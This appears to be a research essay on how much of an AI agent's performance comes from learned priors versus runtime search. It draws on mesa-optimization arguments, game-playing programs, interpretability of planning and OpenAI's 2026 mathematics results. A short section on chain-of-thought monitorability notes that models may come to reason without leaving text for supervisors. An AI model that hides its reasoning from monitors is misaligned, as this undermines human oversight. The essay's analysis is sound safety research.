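| 10 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 0.2 |

In the last column, search gives one fifth as many bits as heuristics do. This ratio is the same at every N because diversity reduces both by the same factor.

An agent probably has to learn some parts of search only once, such as breaking a problem into pieces, and other parts again in each new kind of situation. Suppose each bit from search takes a + bN units of training, where N is the number of kinds of situation, a is the one-time part and b is the part that recurs. For the same amount of training, search then gives N/(a + bN) times as many bits as heuristics, and this ratio levels off at 1/b as N grows. With a = 45 and b = 0.5, search overtakes heuristics at N = 90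 but never becomes more than twice as good. With b = 0.01, it could become nearly a hundred times as good. If b is above 1, search never overtakes heuristics.

The dispute in this model is about b, the number of bits of training it takes to make search one bit better in one new kind of situation. Heuristics need exactly one bit of training for the same improvement, and search does better than heuristics in a varied world only if b is less than one.

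Hubinger and colleagues' justification holds for the code of a search algorithm, which can be the same everywhere, as it is for Levin search. But s counts the bits that the search delivers within the available time. To get more than about 20 bits out of a million tries, the searcher needs heuristics or feedback on partial solutions, and something must supply them.

### Memorizing urns

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied the effect of diversity in small transformers. In one of their three settings, each training sequence is a series of balls drawn from one of D urns, and each urn has its own mixture of ball types. The network has to predict the next ball. One way is to memorize all D urns, work out which one the balls are coming from, and predict from its mixture. Another is to use a rule that works for any urn. For m types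 of ball, it gives each type a chance of

(balls of that type so far + 1) ÷ (all balls so far + m)

which is Laplace's rule of succession extended from two outcomes to m.

When there were few urns, the networks memorized them. As the number of urns rose and the amount of training stayed the same, the networks switched to the general rule and could then make predictions about urns they had never seen. The same shift appeared in linear regression and classification.

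Longer training reversed the shift at intermediate values of D. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The general rule has a short description, so a network with a bias toward simplicity learns it early. Memorization predicts the training sequences slightly better, and with enough training this advantage outweighs the bias. A formula based on this trade-off, with only three fitted constants per setting, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly. As D increased, the time until a network went back to memorizing grew more than proportionally. Wider networks also memorized more, as if their bias toward simplicity were weaker.

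These results support the claim that varied training favors one general method over many specific ones. They are much weaker evidence about search, because the general rule is a formula that the network applies without comparing candidates. The new urns also came from the same distribution as the training urns, so the general rule is itself a prior fitted to a whole family of urns rather than to specific ones.

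### Direct and amortized optimization

Machine learning has a standard way to describe the two kinds of method. Beren Millidge set it out for AI safety researchers in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Conjecture is a company that works on AI safety). Direct optimization computes a solution when the problem arrives, while amortized optimization is what the shopping agent used once it could go straight from calendar to time slot. In symbols, for a problem x and a solution y:

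direct: choose the y with the highest score(x, y), again for every new x

amortized: choose parameters φ once, so that g_φ(x) comes close to the known solutions in a dataset, and then answer every new x with g_φ(x)

Direct and amortized optimizers would differ even with unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortized optimizer would find the best probability distribution over solutions given its training data. If the data were a million chess games between amateurs, a perfect amortized player would predict amateur moves, including blunders, as well as possible. A perfect direct player would need only the rules, and it would never lose a game it could have drawn.

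Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. The training data doesn't include such a book, but it does include people's guesses about what one might contain. The better the model predicts its data, the more its answer will resemble those guesses.

The direct optimizer's advantage also depends on knowledge, because it finds the best solution to the problem as its world model and scoring rule describe it. The rules of chess are a complete and exact world model. A company planning a product launch has nothing comparable, and if its model is wrong, even unlimited search will only find the plan that is best according to that model, which may not work in practice.

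Direct optimization with limited computing power is constrained by the exponential growth in the number of possibilities. If each chess position allows 30 moves, looking 10 moves ahead means examining about 590 trillion sequences, and ten times as much computing power extends the search by only two thirds of a move. If a learned network picks out three promising moves in each position, only 59,049 sequences remain. Provided the network never discards the right move, it has supplied 33 of the 49 bits needed to single out one sequence, and the search supplies the other 16.

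This saving explains why most systems that use direct optimization combine it with the amortized kind. In the game-playing programs AlphaGo and EfficientZero, a network suggests moves to the search, and a learned estimate of how good a position is lets the search stop early. Direct optimization alone has done worse in settings where there are very many possible actions, chance plays a large role, or information is hidden. Millidge expects, with considerable uncertainty, that the first general AI systems will be hybrids that rely mostly on amortized optimization.

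The way a system was trained doesn't determine whether it searches or relies on stored heuristics. For some problems, the best mapping from inputs to outputs may be one that solves the problem inside the network. For instance, language models can fit a line to examples in their prompt, and may do this with an internal step-by-step algorithm. Millidge thought a powerful search would be hard to fit into a single forward pass, the fixed sequence of computations that produces one token. But a search could form across many passes, because a language model reads its own earlier output and can store intermediate results there.

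### Wentworth's case for general-purpose search

In the toy model's terms, Wentworth argues that b is small because the agent can itself produce the heuristics it needs for each new kind of problem. Problem relaxation, the source of the straight-line guide for mazes, takes a problem and returns a heuristic for it, so training has to supply the procedure only once.

Training can also favor a general planner because such a planner can be used recursively. A drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can be split into two smaller route-finding problems, Los Angeles to Sacramento and Sacramento to Seattle. A planner that accepts any start and end point can call itself to solve both, but one with Seattle built in as its goal can't find the route to Sacramento. The ability to take in new goals is therefore useful even to an agent with only one final goal.

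Wentworth's remaining argument, about compression, extends one that Hubinger and colleagues made. Suppose a network has to get through one long maze. It could store every turn, which takes 10,000 bits if there are 10,000 junctions with two exits each, but a program that can search any maze takes a few lines of code. A training process that prefers short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze solver from a single maze. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* makes the related point that a table of answers keeps growing with the number of entries even under the best possible compression, while a program that computes the answers need not.

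Wentworth argues that gradient descent tends to find policies with short descriptions because a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves the others free to vary, so more settings of the network implement it. Suppose a policy works only if each parameter it uses is correct to one part in a thousand, or about 10 bits. A policy that uses 100 fewer parameters then occupies about 2^1000 times as much of the space of possible networks, so training is far more likely to find it.

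In a comment on the post, Thane Ruthenis added that the world itself selects for generality. Agents often face problems whose answers they could not have memorized, and if failure is fatal, only agents that can solve new problems will survive. Wentworth agreed that the post should have included this.

### Vendrov's objection: search uses up computation

Vendrov had argued a few days earlier that gradient descent doesn't select for search, in his narrow sense of the word. He objected mainly to the compression argument, because a short program can be hopelessly slow. One of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it is in order, but for 20 items this takes about 2.4 quintillion shuffles on average. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, and Vendrov thinks this preference misleads them about what training will find.

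Gradient descent trains a network with fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov's example is a network that can do at most 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training adjusts the parameters to get the best approximate answer within these limits. Any computation used to compare candidates can't also be used for a better policy.

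Suppose a network solves the maze by searching outward from the entrance, getting one junction further with each step. With 50 steps it cannot find a path longer than 50 junctions, however short its program is. A network that has stored the turns can read them out. But stored turns are useless if the maze is different every time, and Vendrov accepted from the start that training might produce search in such cases. He also accepted that evolution differs from gradient descent, because a genome is far too small to specify each connection in a brain, so evolution favors compact designs.

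In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov said it had moved him substantially toward expecting learned planners that resemble A*, despite the extra computation. A* is a standard route-finding algorithm that uses a heuristic to decide which partial routes to extend. Vendrov agreed that general-purpose generators of heuristics, such as relaxation, are a strong reason to expect such planners. He thought recursion was an even stronger reason, but only for recurrent networks, which can feed their results back into themselves. Transformers, the usual design for language models, were not recurrent in this sense.

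Vendrov kept his objection to the compression argument. He argued that large networks generalize because training favors parameters with small values, which is different from favoring short descriptions. He also doubted the argument about parameter space. If most of a model's parameters were free to vary, researchers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance fell sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that it would already be a lot if half of all directions in parameter space were free, and that free directions need not line up with individual parameters that researchers could delete. Bushnaq also had some mathematics suggesting that small parameter values and short descriptions are related. Vendrov said he would change his mind if the two produced roughly the same selection pressure.

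Later experiments support Wentworth's view that networks prefer simple solutions. Goldblum and colleagues could compress trained networks enough to guarantee much of their accuracy, and the urn experiments are hard to explain without a simplicity bias. But these results don't show that the bias is strong enough to outweigh the computation that a search needs. The urn experiments suggest that the bias matters less in larger networks and after longer training.

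The two sides were also closer on computation than their exchange makes it seem. Hubinger and colleagues had already written that penalizing running time would make learned searchers less likely, and that the ability to save and recall intermediate results would make them more likely. They also saw gradient descent as an obstacle, because it improves a network in small steps and a search algorithm may be useless until most of its parts are in place.

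Vendrov's point about recurrence has become much weaker since 2022. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering gets extra sequential steps with every word, and it can look up its earlier results in the text. The limit of 50 steps then applies to each word rather than to the whole solution. This removes a barrier to search across many passes, but it doesn't show how much a given model searches.

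### What an agent must know to reach many goals

The arguments so far are about what training is likely to produce. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals contains a world model, however the agent was produced.

Their environment has a finite number of states. The agent always sees its current state and has at least two actions. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and the agent can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach state A at some point, then be in state B on the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

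The regret condition says how competent the agent must be. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least

(1 − δ) × the best chance that any agent could have

where δ is the largest permitted shortfall. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time on a goal for which the best possible rate is 80 percent.

The theorem shows that anyone who can see which actions such an agent chooses for which goals can calculate the probabilities that govern its environment. For a transition with probability p, the error is at most

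√(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 10 percentage points at depth 51 and about 2 at depth 1,001. For a rare transition with p = 0.01, the error at depth 51 could be 2 percentage points, which is twice the probability. An agent can therefore meet the condition without knowing much about rare events.

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability p, and the agent has a goal it can reach in two ways. It can turn left first, and succeed if the door then opens at most k times in 20 presses, or turn right first, and succeed if the door opens more than k times. A competent agent will choose the option more likely to succeed. If it turns right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 on, the door opens about 7 times in 20, so p is about 0.35. Doing this for every state and action gives the whole world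 model.

This result depends on goals that span more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals that concern only the next step without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

They tested the method on a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, which violates the regret condition. The recovered world model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank with depth at the rate the theorem predicts. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) has since proved a version of the theorem that needs only low average regret over the goals in the test. The proof uses the fact that an agent with low regret can't often choose the worse option when one is clearly better. If one option succeeds 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent, an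 agent with a regret of 5 percent picks the worse one at most 7.5 percent of the time.

Nayebi's version also covers agents that choose partly at random, as does Cifuentes (2026), *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. For such agents, Cifuentes requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between left and right always gets at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing.

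### A world model without a search

An agent can satisfy the theorem without searching. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The proof requires little planning. In the door example, the agent has to choose only its first turn carefully. Cifuentes points out that it can then move at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually press the button often enough. A table that lists the right first turn for each bet would pass the test. It would contain the world model in the theorem's sense, since anyone could calculate the probabilities from it, but it would never compare two plans.

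A table could not cover all goals, though, because even an environment with only two states and two actions has more than 2^256 possible goals of depth two. An agent that does well on all of them must therefore work out its answers in some more compact way, so the compression argument applies again. Searching through a world model is an obvious way to do this, but the theorem doesn't rule out others.

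The theorem also keeps the environment fixed and varies only the goals. The strong form of the fitted-prior view is about agents that move to a new environment. Its defenders can accept everything that Richens and colleagues prove, because an accurate world model is a prior that fits one environment very well. Richens and colleagues add that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in an old one, because the agent must also know which parts of the environment cause changes in which others. In environments that nobody can model well in advance, they expect that agents will have to learn on the spot, at whatever speed the environment allows. Nayebi's results have a similar limit, because passing a set of tests requires an agent to represent only the distinctions those tests cover.

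*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes a theorem about internal structure that Wentworth hoped to prove: a system that reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains both a world model and a search process. He had not proved it when the post appeared. Richens and colleagues have since proved something like the world-model half for simple environments. The search half still lacks a proof, so researchers have to examine trained networks or measure how much worse the networks do when they cannot search.

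## How much of measured performance comes from learned knowledge, and how much from search?

Researchers can measure the contributions of learned knowledge and search most clearly in board games, because a game program's search is usually a separate piece of code that they can switch off. They can't do this with language models, so they have to infer each contribution from how results change when a model gets more attempts, more time to think or a different surrounding program, and from what they find inside the network.

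### Go with and without look-ahead

The best-known measurement comes from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017), which describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. With 5 seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. Its neural network alone, always playing its highest-probability move, had a rating of 3,055.

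These are Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A gap of 200 points gives the stronger player about a 75 percent chance of winning, and every 120 points doubles the odds. The gap of 2,130 points corresponds to odds of roughly 200,000 to 1. Nobody plays enough games to observe such odds directly, so the figure is inferred from a series of results between players of more similar strength.

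The network was a strong player even without look-ahead. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, had a rating of only 3,144, although it used 176 graphics processors for its search. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win more than a third of its games against AlphaGo Fan.

The zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, so dividing 3,055 by 5,185 does not show that the network accounts for 59 percent of the program's strength. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change that percentage without changing the result of any game.

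The 2,130 points also came partly from the network, because the search used it to choose which moves to examine and to judge the positions they led to. A worse network would have made the search worse. Silver and colleagues also trained four network designs on the same games and compared them with the search and thinking time fixed. The best design was about 1,200 points stronger than the one from an earlier AlphaGo. Search and prior multiply each other's effect here, the kind of interaction Qin and Zhang warned about.

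### How search becomes prior

AlphaGo Zero's search builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

average result so far + bonus

The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it, so the search favors promising moves at first and tries neglected ones later. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win from there, and the program updates the averages along the path. After 1,600 simulations, the program converts each move's visit count into a probability of playing it.

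The network then trains on these results. It produces move probabilities p and a prediction v of the winner, the search produces improved probabilities π, and the game produces an actual winner z. Gradient descent makes the following quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner, and the second penalizes disagreement with the search. The last term discourages large parameters θ, and c sets how strongly it does so.

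Suppose the network gives a good move a probability of 10 percent, and search raises it to 75 percent. Training pushes the network's own probability toward 75 percent. If it gets there, the network will give the move 7.5 times its earlier probability, so about 2.9 bits will have moved from search to the prior. The next search in a similar position starts from this better prior and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

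In the first training run, the program played 4.9 million games in about three days. If a game lasts 200 moves, that amounts to about 1.6 trillion simulations. The network rated 3,055 came from a longer run of 29 million games. Switching off search during a match therefore removes only the search the program would have done in that match, and the network still benefits from the search done during training.

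Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player defeated it within a day of training. Millidge described this difference between predicting what players do and finding what wins. The self-play loop can produce a better prior than any in the human data because the rules of Go determine the winner of every finished game without error.

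Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to put a chess engine's search into a network in a single step. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, one of the strongest engines, evaluate the possible moves for 50 milliseconds each. This produced about 15 billion evaluations and took about 24 years of engine time. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. Without explicit search, it reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on the website Lichess.

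Most positions in a chess game are new, so the network could not have played this well by looking up stored evaluations. It still fell short of Stockfish, so training had not captured everything the search could do. The network may also compare alternatives internally, even though it has no separate search program.

### What more training can replace

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search. He used Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He then had saved versions of the networks play with searches of 1 to 512 nodes, where each node is one position in the search tree.

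On the 9 × 9 board, an agent trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much runtime computation to reach the same playing strength. This held until the search had shrunk to a single node. At this rate, reducing a 512-node search to a single node would take about 200 times as much training computation.

Jones had expected runtime to require far less computation than training, and in absolute numbers it does. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reused his data for one network, gives about 4.1 million operations per node. Suppose that training has used 10^15 operations and that the player searches 512 nodes per move. Ten times the training adds 9 × 10^15 operations and reduces the search needed to about 34 nodes, saving 2 billion operations per move. It takes about 4.6 million moves for these savings to equal the additional training computation.

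Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. Hubinger and colleagues build the same difference into their toy model by dividing training among N situations. A comparison of the compute needed for training and search therefore has to account for how often an agent will meet similar problems. A company that answers millions of routine questions should store more knowledge in the network, while a mathematician with one open problem may do better to rely on search.

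Jones also found that a Hex player with twice its opponent's computation wins about two thirds of the time. He points out that the same would be true of a game in which players draw random numbers and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, the first has a two-thirds chance of drawing the highest. Strength in Hex might therefore come from sampling more strategies, although Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence.

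These exchange rates don't seem to hold for games in general. In Hex, the odds of winning grow roughly as training computation to the power 1.3, so ten times the computation multiplies them by about 20. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found much smaller exponents for AlphaZero in Connect Four and Pentago. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, the same increase would multiply the odds by only about 3. All of these games also have exact rules that a program can easily simulate. Search with a faulty world model would probably stop helping much sooner.

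### Look-ahead inside a network

A network without a search program might still have learned to plan. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for planning in the move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source engine, with the engine's search turned off. They used positions that call for a particular sequence of moves.

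"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" describes replacing the network's internal activity at single squares of the board with activity from a slightly different position. The replacement disrupted the network's choice of move unusually strongly at the square to which the player would move on its next turn, after the opponent's reply. A probe, a small program trained to read information out of a network's activity, identified that later move correctly 92 percent of the time. Some parts of the network carried information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones.

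The network represents a good continuation and needs that representation to choose the right first move. This shows look-ahead, but not necessarily search in Vendrov's narrow sense, because the network could have found the continuation by recognizing a familiar pattern several moves long. To show search, we would also want evidence that the network evaluates rival continuations and rejects them.

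In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get a box stuck for good. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in planner or model of the rules. Using probes, they could read from the network's internal state where the agent would later walk and push boxes. When they changed these internal plans, the agent's behavior changed accordingly.

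The agent planned forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, along several routes at once, much like a standard search method. It also solved more levels when given extra computing steps before moving, and this ability appeared at about the same stage of training as the plans did. A fixed mapping from positions to moves would not improve with extra steps, so this is good evidence that training can produce runtime search in a network that can reuse its own results. The evidence comes from only one game, whose rules never change.

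Language models plan too, at least over short distances. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, words that could end the second line were active inside it before it began that line. In one couplet that rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers suppressed "rabbit", and the model wrote a different line leading to another suitable ending, such as "habit". Having more than one candidate active looks a little like search, although a well-fitted prior over rhymes could supply both without testing either.

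*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that the language models it studied do arithmetic by combining many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, rather than by following one general procedure like the one children learn at school. A neuron might respond when a number falls within a certain range, or when a result has a certain remainder. No single neuron is reliable, but together they favor the right answer. Lindsey and colleagues saw something similar in Claude. When it added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5.

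So the same kind of training can produce both planning and collections of heuristics, sometimes in one model. The arithmetic result seems to count against the idea that training favors short general programs, since long addition is a very short program. But long addition needs one step per digit, and a model that must answer immediately has few steps available. Vendrov emphasized this computational requirement.

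### What repeated sampling measures

With a language model, the simplest form of runtime search is to ask the same question many times and check every answer. If the chance that one answer is right is p, the chance that at least one of k answers is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Here are the results for four problems of different difficulty, with the average in the last row.

| Chance per answer | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
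|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Average | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% |

The chance of solving any one problem rises from near zero to near certainty over a fairly narrow range in the number of answers sampled. The average across problems climbs slowly, by about 25 percentage points for each tenfold increase in answers, because each increase brings another problem within reach. The shape of this curve therefore reflects the model's prior. For example, the rise between 100 and 1,000 answers comes mostly from problems that the model solves once in every few hundred tries.

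Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that the share of problems solved often kept rising as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude. On a benchmark of real software faults, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with a single attempt. Going from 1 to 250 independent attempts adds at most 8 bits of search, so the weaker model's prior was only a few bits short of a solution for many of these faults.

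The software's test suites could identify the correct repairs. Where no automatic checker existed, Brown and colleagues chose answers by majority vote or with another model trained to judge them, and the gains leveled off after several hundred samples. The right answer was often among the samples, but neither method could reliably identify it.

High success after very many samples can also be weak evidence of a model's ability. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, blind guessing finds it within 1,000 tries 63 percent of the time. The curve is informative about a model only when compared with blind guessing on the same problems.

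Reasoning models search differently because they write out a long chain of thought in which later steps can build on earlier failures. An OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 mathematical olympiad, and the researcher Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that the team had extended its thinking time from minutes to hours late in the project, with "surprising gains". Those gains can exceed what the same number of independent tries would give, because a failed step may show which part of the approach was wrong. The gain therefore depends on both the extra time and what training taught the model about using it.

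### Taking AlphaEvolve apart

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, adds a search program to a language model. It keeps a collection of programs and gives the model some of the better ones with their scores. The model generates changes, an automatic checker runs and scores the new programs, and the best ones join the collection. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969.

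Three changes to the system each made its results worse. The first gave the model the same starting program every time instead of the improved ones, the second removed most of the background information from the prompt, and the third used only a small language model. The test tasks were finding faster matrix multiplication and arranging as many equal spheres as possible so that all touch a central one.

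The first of these versions amounts to repeated sampling from a fixed prior. Suppose a good program needs ten successive changes, and the model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of proposing each at the right moment. Getting all ten at once would take about 10^20 attempts on average, but only about 1,000 if the checker rewards each change as it comes. The 40-switch lock that clicks is an extreme case of the same effect.

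A better language model raises the one-in-a-hundred chance for each of the ten changes. If the chance rises to one in ten, the same path takes about 100 attempts with feedback and 10 billion without it. Removing either the good model or the feedback can therefore eliminate most of the result. The experiments show that AlphaEvolve needs both, but they don't measure how much each contributes to a discovery. They also cover only tasks where a program can score partial progress.

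### Reasoning that leaves no text

A natural way to turn off a language model's search would be to make it answer without writing anything first. This would remove search much less completely than turning off tree search does in AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* studies how the usefulness of written reasoning for supervising a model changes with runtime computation, reinforcement learning and pretraining. Better pretraining may also let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

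A test score without written reasoning gives only an upper limit on the contribution of heuristics, because it doesn't show whether the model used a stored answer or searched internally. A later model may be able to do at once what an earlier one had to work out in text, like a chess player who no longer needs to calculate a familiar tactic. That would favor the prior. But a better pretrained model is often also larger, with more computation for every token, and it might use that computation for brief internal searches of the kind seen in Sokoban.

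### Four thousand open problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI sorted them into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

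Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Of all the problems attempted, 9 percent were solved or saw progress, and about 6 percent were fully solved. The release included a complete proof for the proof checker Lean for 42 percent of the results. OpenAI withdrew three proofs soon afterward, and 14 others needed repairs. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, which are often the easiest kind of result to find by trial and error.

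These problems were open, so the model can't have copied their solutions from its training data. In that sense a learned system has gone beyond its data, and on a large scale. It's harder to say how far, because a new proof can still consist of familiar parts.

This argument arose from an earlier OpenAI result, recounted in the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The blogger vzocca argued in *A Discovery by Accident?* that every technique in the disproof already existed and only the combination was new. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 could also find the disproof. It is unclear how much prompting either success took, and anyone repeating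 the disproof has the advantage of knowing that the conjecture is false.

Some of the October results look similar. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Another proof settles whether any algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they couldn't define the whole numbers within the fractions in the required way, and the model found a proof that doesn't need such a definition.

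Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the papers contain clever new ideas. He also cites Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about the limits of approximate computation. She thinks the model invented a completely new construction to prove it. A new construction is stronger evidence that the model went beyond its training data than a new combination of existing ideas would be.

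Finding a new combination of known techniques can be hard, though. If a proof combines five techniques in the right order from a stock of 1,000, there are about 2^50 (roughly a quadrillion) possible sequences. An agent that knows every technique still needs about 50 bits of information to pick out the right one.

### Where did those bits come from?

The amount of computation used at runtime limits how much of a result could have come from blind search. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful subscription service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000.

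With 20 million tokens, an agent that spends 1,000 tokens on each idea can try 20,000 ideas, which is about 14 bits of search. With 1 million tokens and 10,000 per idea, it can try only 100, which is less than 7 bits. So at least about 36 of the 50 bits in the example must have come from somewhere else. Either training had made the right combination far more likely than most, or the agent got feedback on partial solutions, for example by noticing that a proposed lemma fails in a small case.

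This makes the October results look much less like brute force than some earlier ones. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes a prompt that told the model to split its work among up to 64 parallel agents. But 64 agents working independently add at most 6 bits of optimization power to what one agent has. Their main benefit may be that they can check one another's work, which helps catch false proofs.

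The published average covers only successful results. If the failed attempts took just as long, OpenAI spent about 32 hours of thinking per result. The average can also hide large differences between results. OpenAI said that the zeta function result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the reasoning for only ten results.

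There was a similar gap in August, when OpenAI announced ten mathematical results that had each cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The number of attempts is known for October, so Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, was wrong to write in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that nothing is known about the failure rate. His complaint about training is stronger, because OpenAI disclosed very little about it.

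AlphaGo Zero thought for 5 seconds per move, but 29 million games of search-guided play had shaped its network. Someone who knew only the thinking time would not have known about that earlier search. Similarly, OpenAI could have trained its model on many millions of attempted proofs, keeping the ones that passed a checker. A three-hour run would then draw on an enormous amount of earlier search. Marcus considers it possible that the system is a clever use of Lean and synthetic data "with no generality whatsoever".

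That seems too strong even if he is right about the training. The results cover most broad areas of mathematics, and fields such as number theory and the theory of computation differ in their objects and methods, so a good part of what the model learned must be useful in many of them. A defender of the strong form of the fitted-prior view can still reply that mathematics is one environment, with abundant text and unusually good checkers, and that the model has a prior that fits it. Nothing in the October release could refute this, because every problem in it is mathematical.

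The contribution of runtime search would be easier to measure, by comparing success rates at different time budgets. Two models might each make progress on 9 percent of the 4,000 problems in three hours, but with only three minutes, one might still make progress on 8 percent and the other on only half a percent. The first would be relying mostly on what training lets it find quickly, and the second on hours of search. OpenAI has published the success rate at only one budget, which is consistent with either case.

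## Does reinforcement learning create ability or bring out what pretraining supplied?

In the language models that outside researchers have studied, reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that pretraining supplied. It can also build abilities that the pretrained model hardly ever shows, but usually only when the model already has the component skills and training leads it to the new ability in steps, for example through easier problems or partial credit. This matters for the strong form of the fitted-prior view because developers use reinforcement learning to get language models to reason at length. If it only sharpens existing abilities, a reasoning model can't go much beyond what it learned in pretraining.

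### No reward without a success

Developers usually train reasoning models on problems that come with a checker. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. The model learns only from its own attempts, so training can't reward a solution that the model never produces.

Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each of two problems. On average, it solves the first once in 10 attempts and the second once in 100,000.

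| | Solves 1 in 10 | Solves 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of successes in 64 attempts | 6.4 | 0.00064 |
| Chance of at least one success | 99.9% | 0.064% |
| Average number of 64-attempt rounds until the first success | 1 | about 1,560 |

GRPO, a common training method, compares each attempt with the others in its group. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the formula for how strongly it pushes an attempt's probability up or down:

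(reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

If 6 of the 64 attempts succeed, each success gets a push of +3.1 and each failure gets −0.3. If only one succeeds, it gets a push of +7.9. But if all 64 fail, every reward equals the average, so every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The second problem may still be within reach. It might consist of five steps, each of which the model gets right one time in ten. If practice on easier problems raises that to one time in two, the model will get all five steps right once in 32 attempts on average, and a group of 64 attempts will contain at least one success 87 percent of the time. Rewarding each correct step separately could have the same effect.

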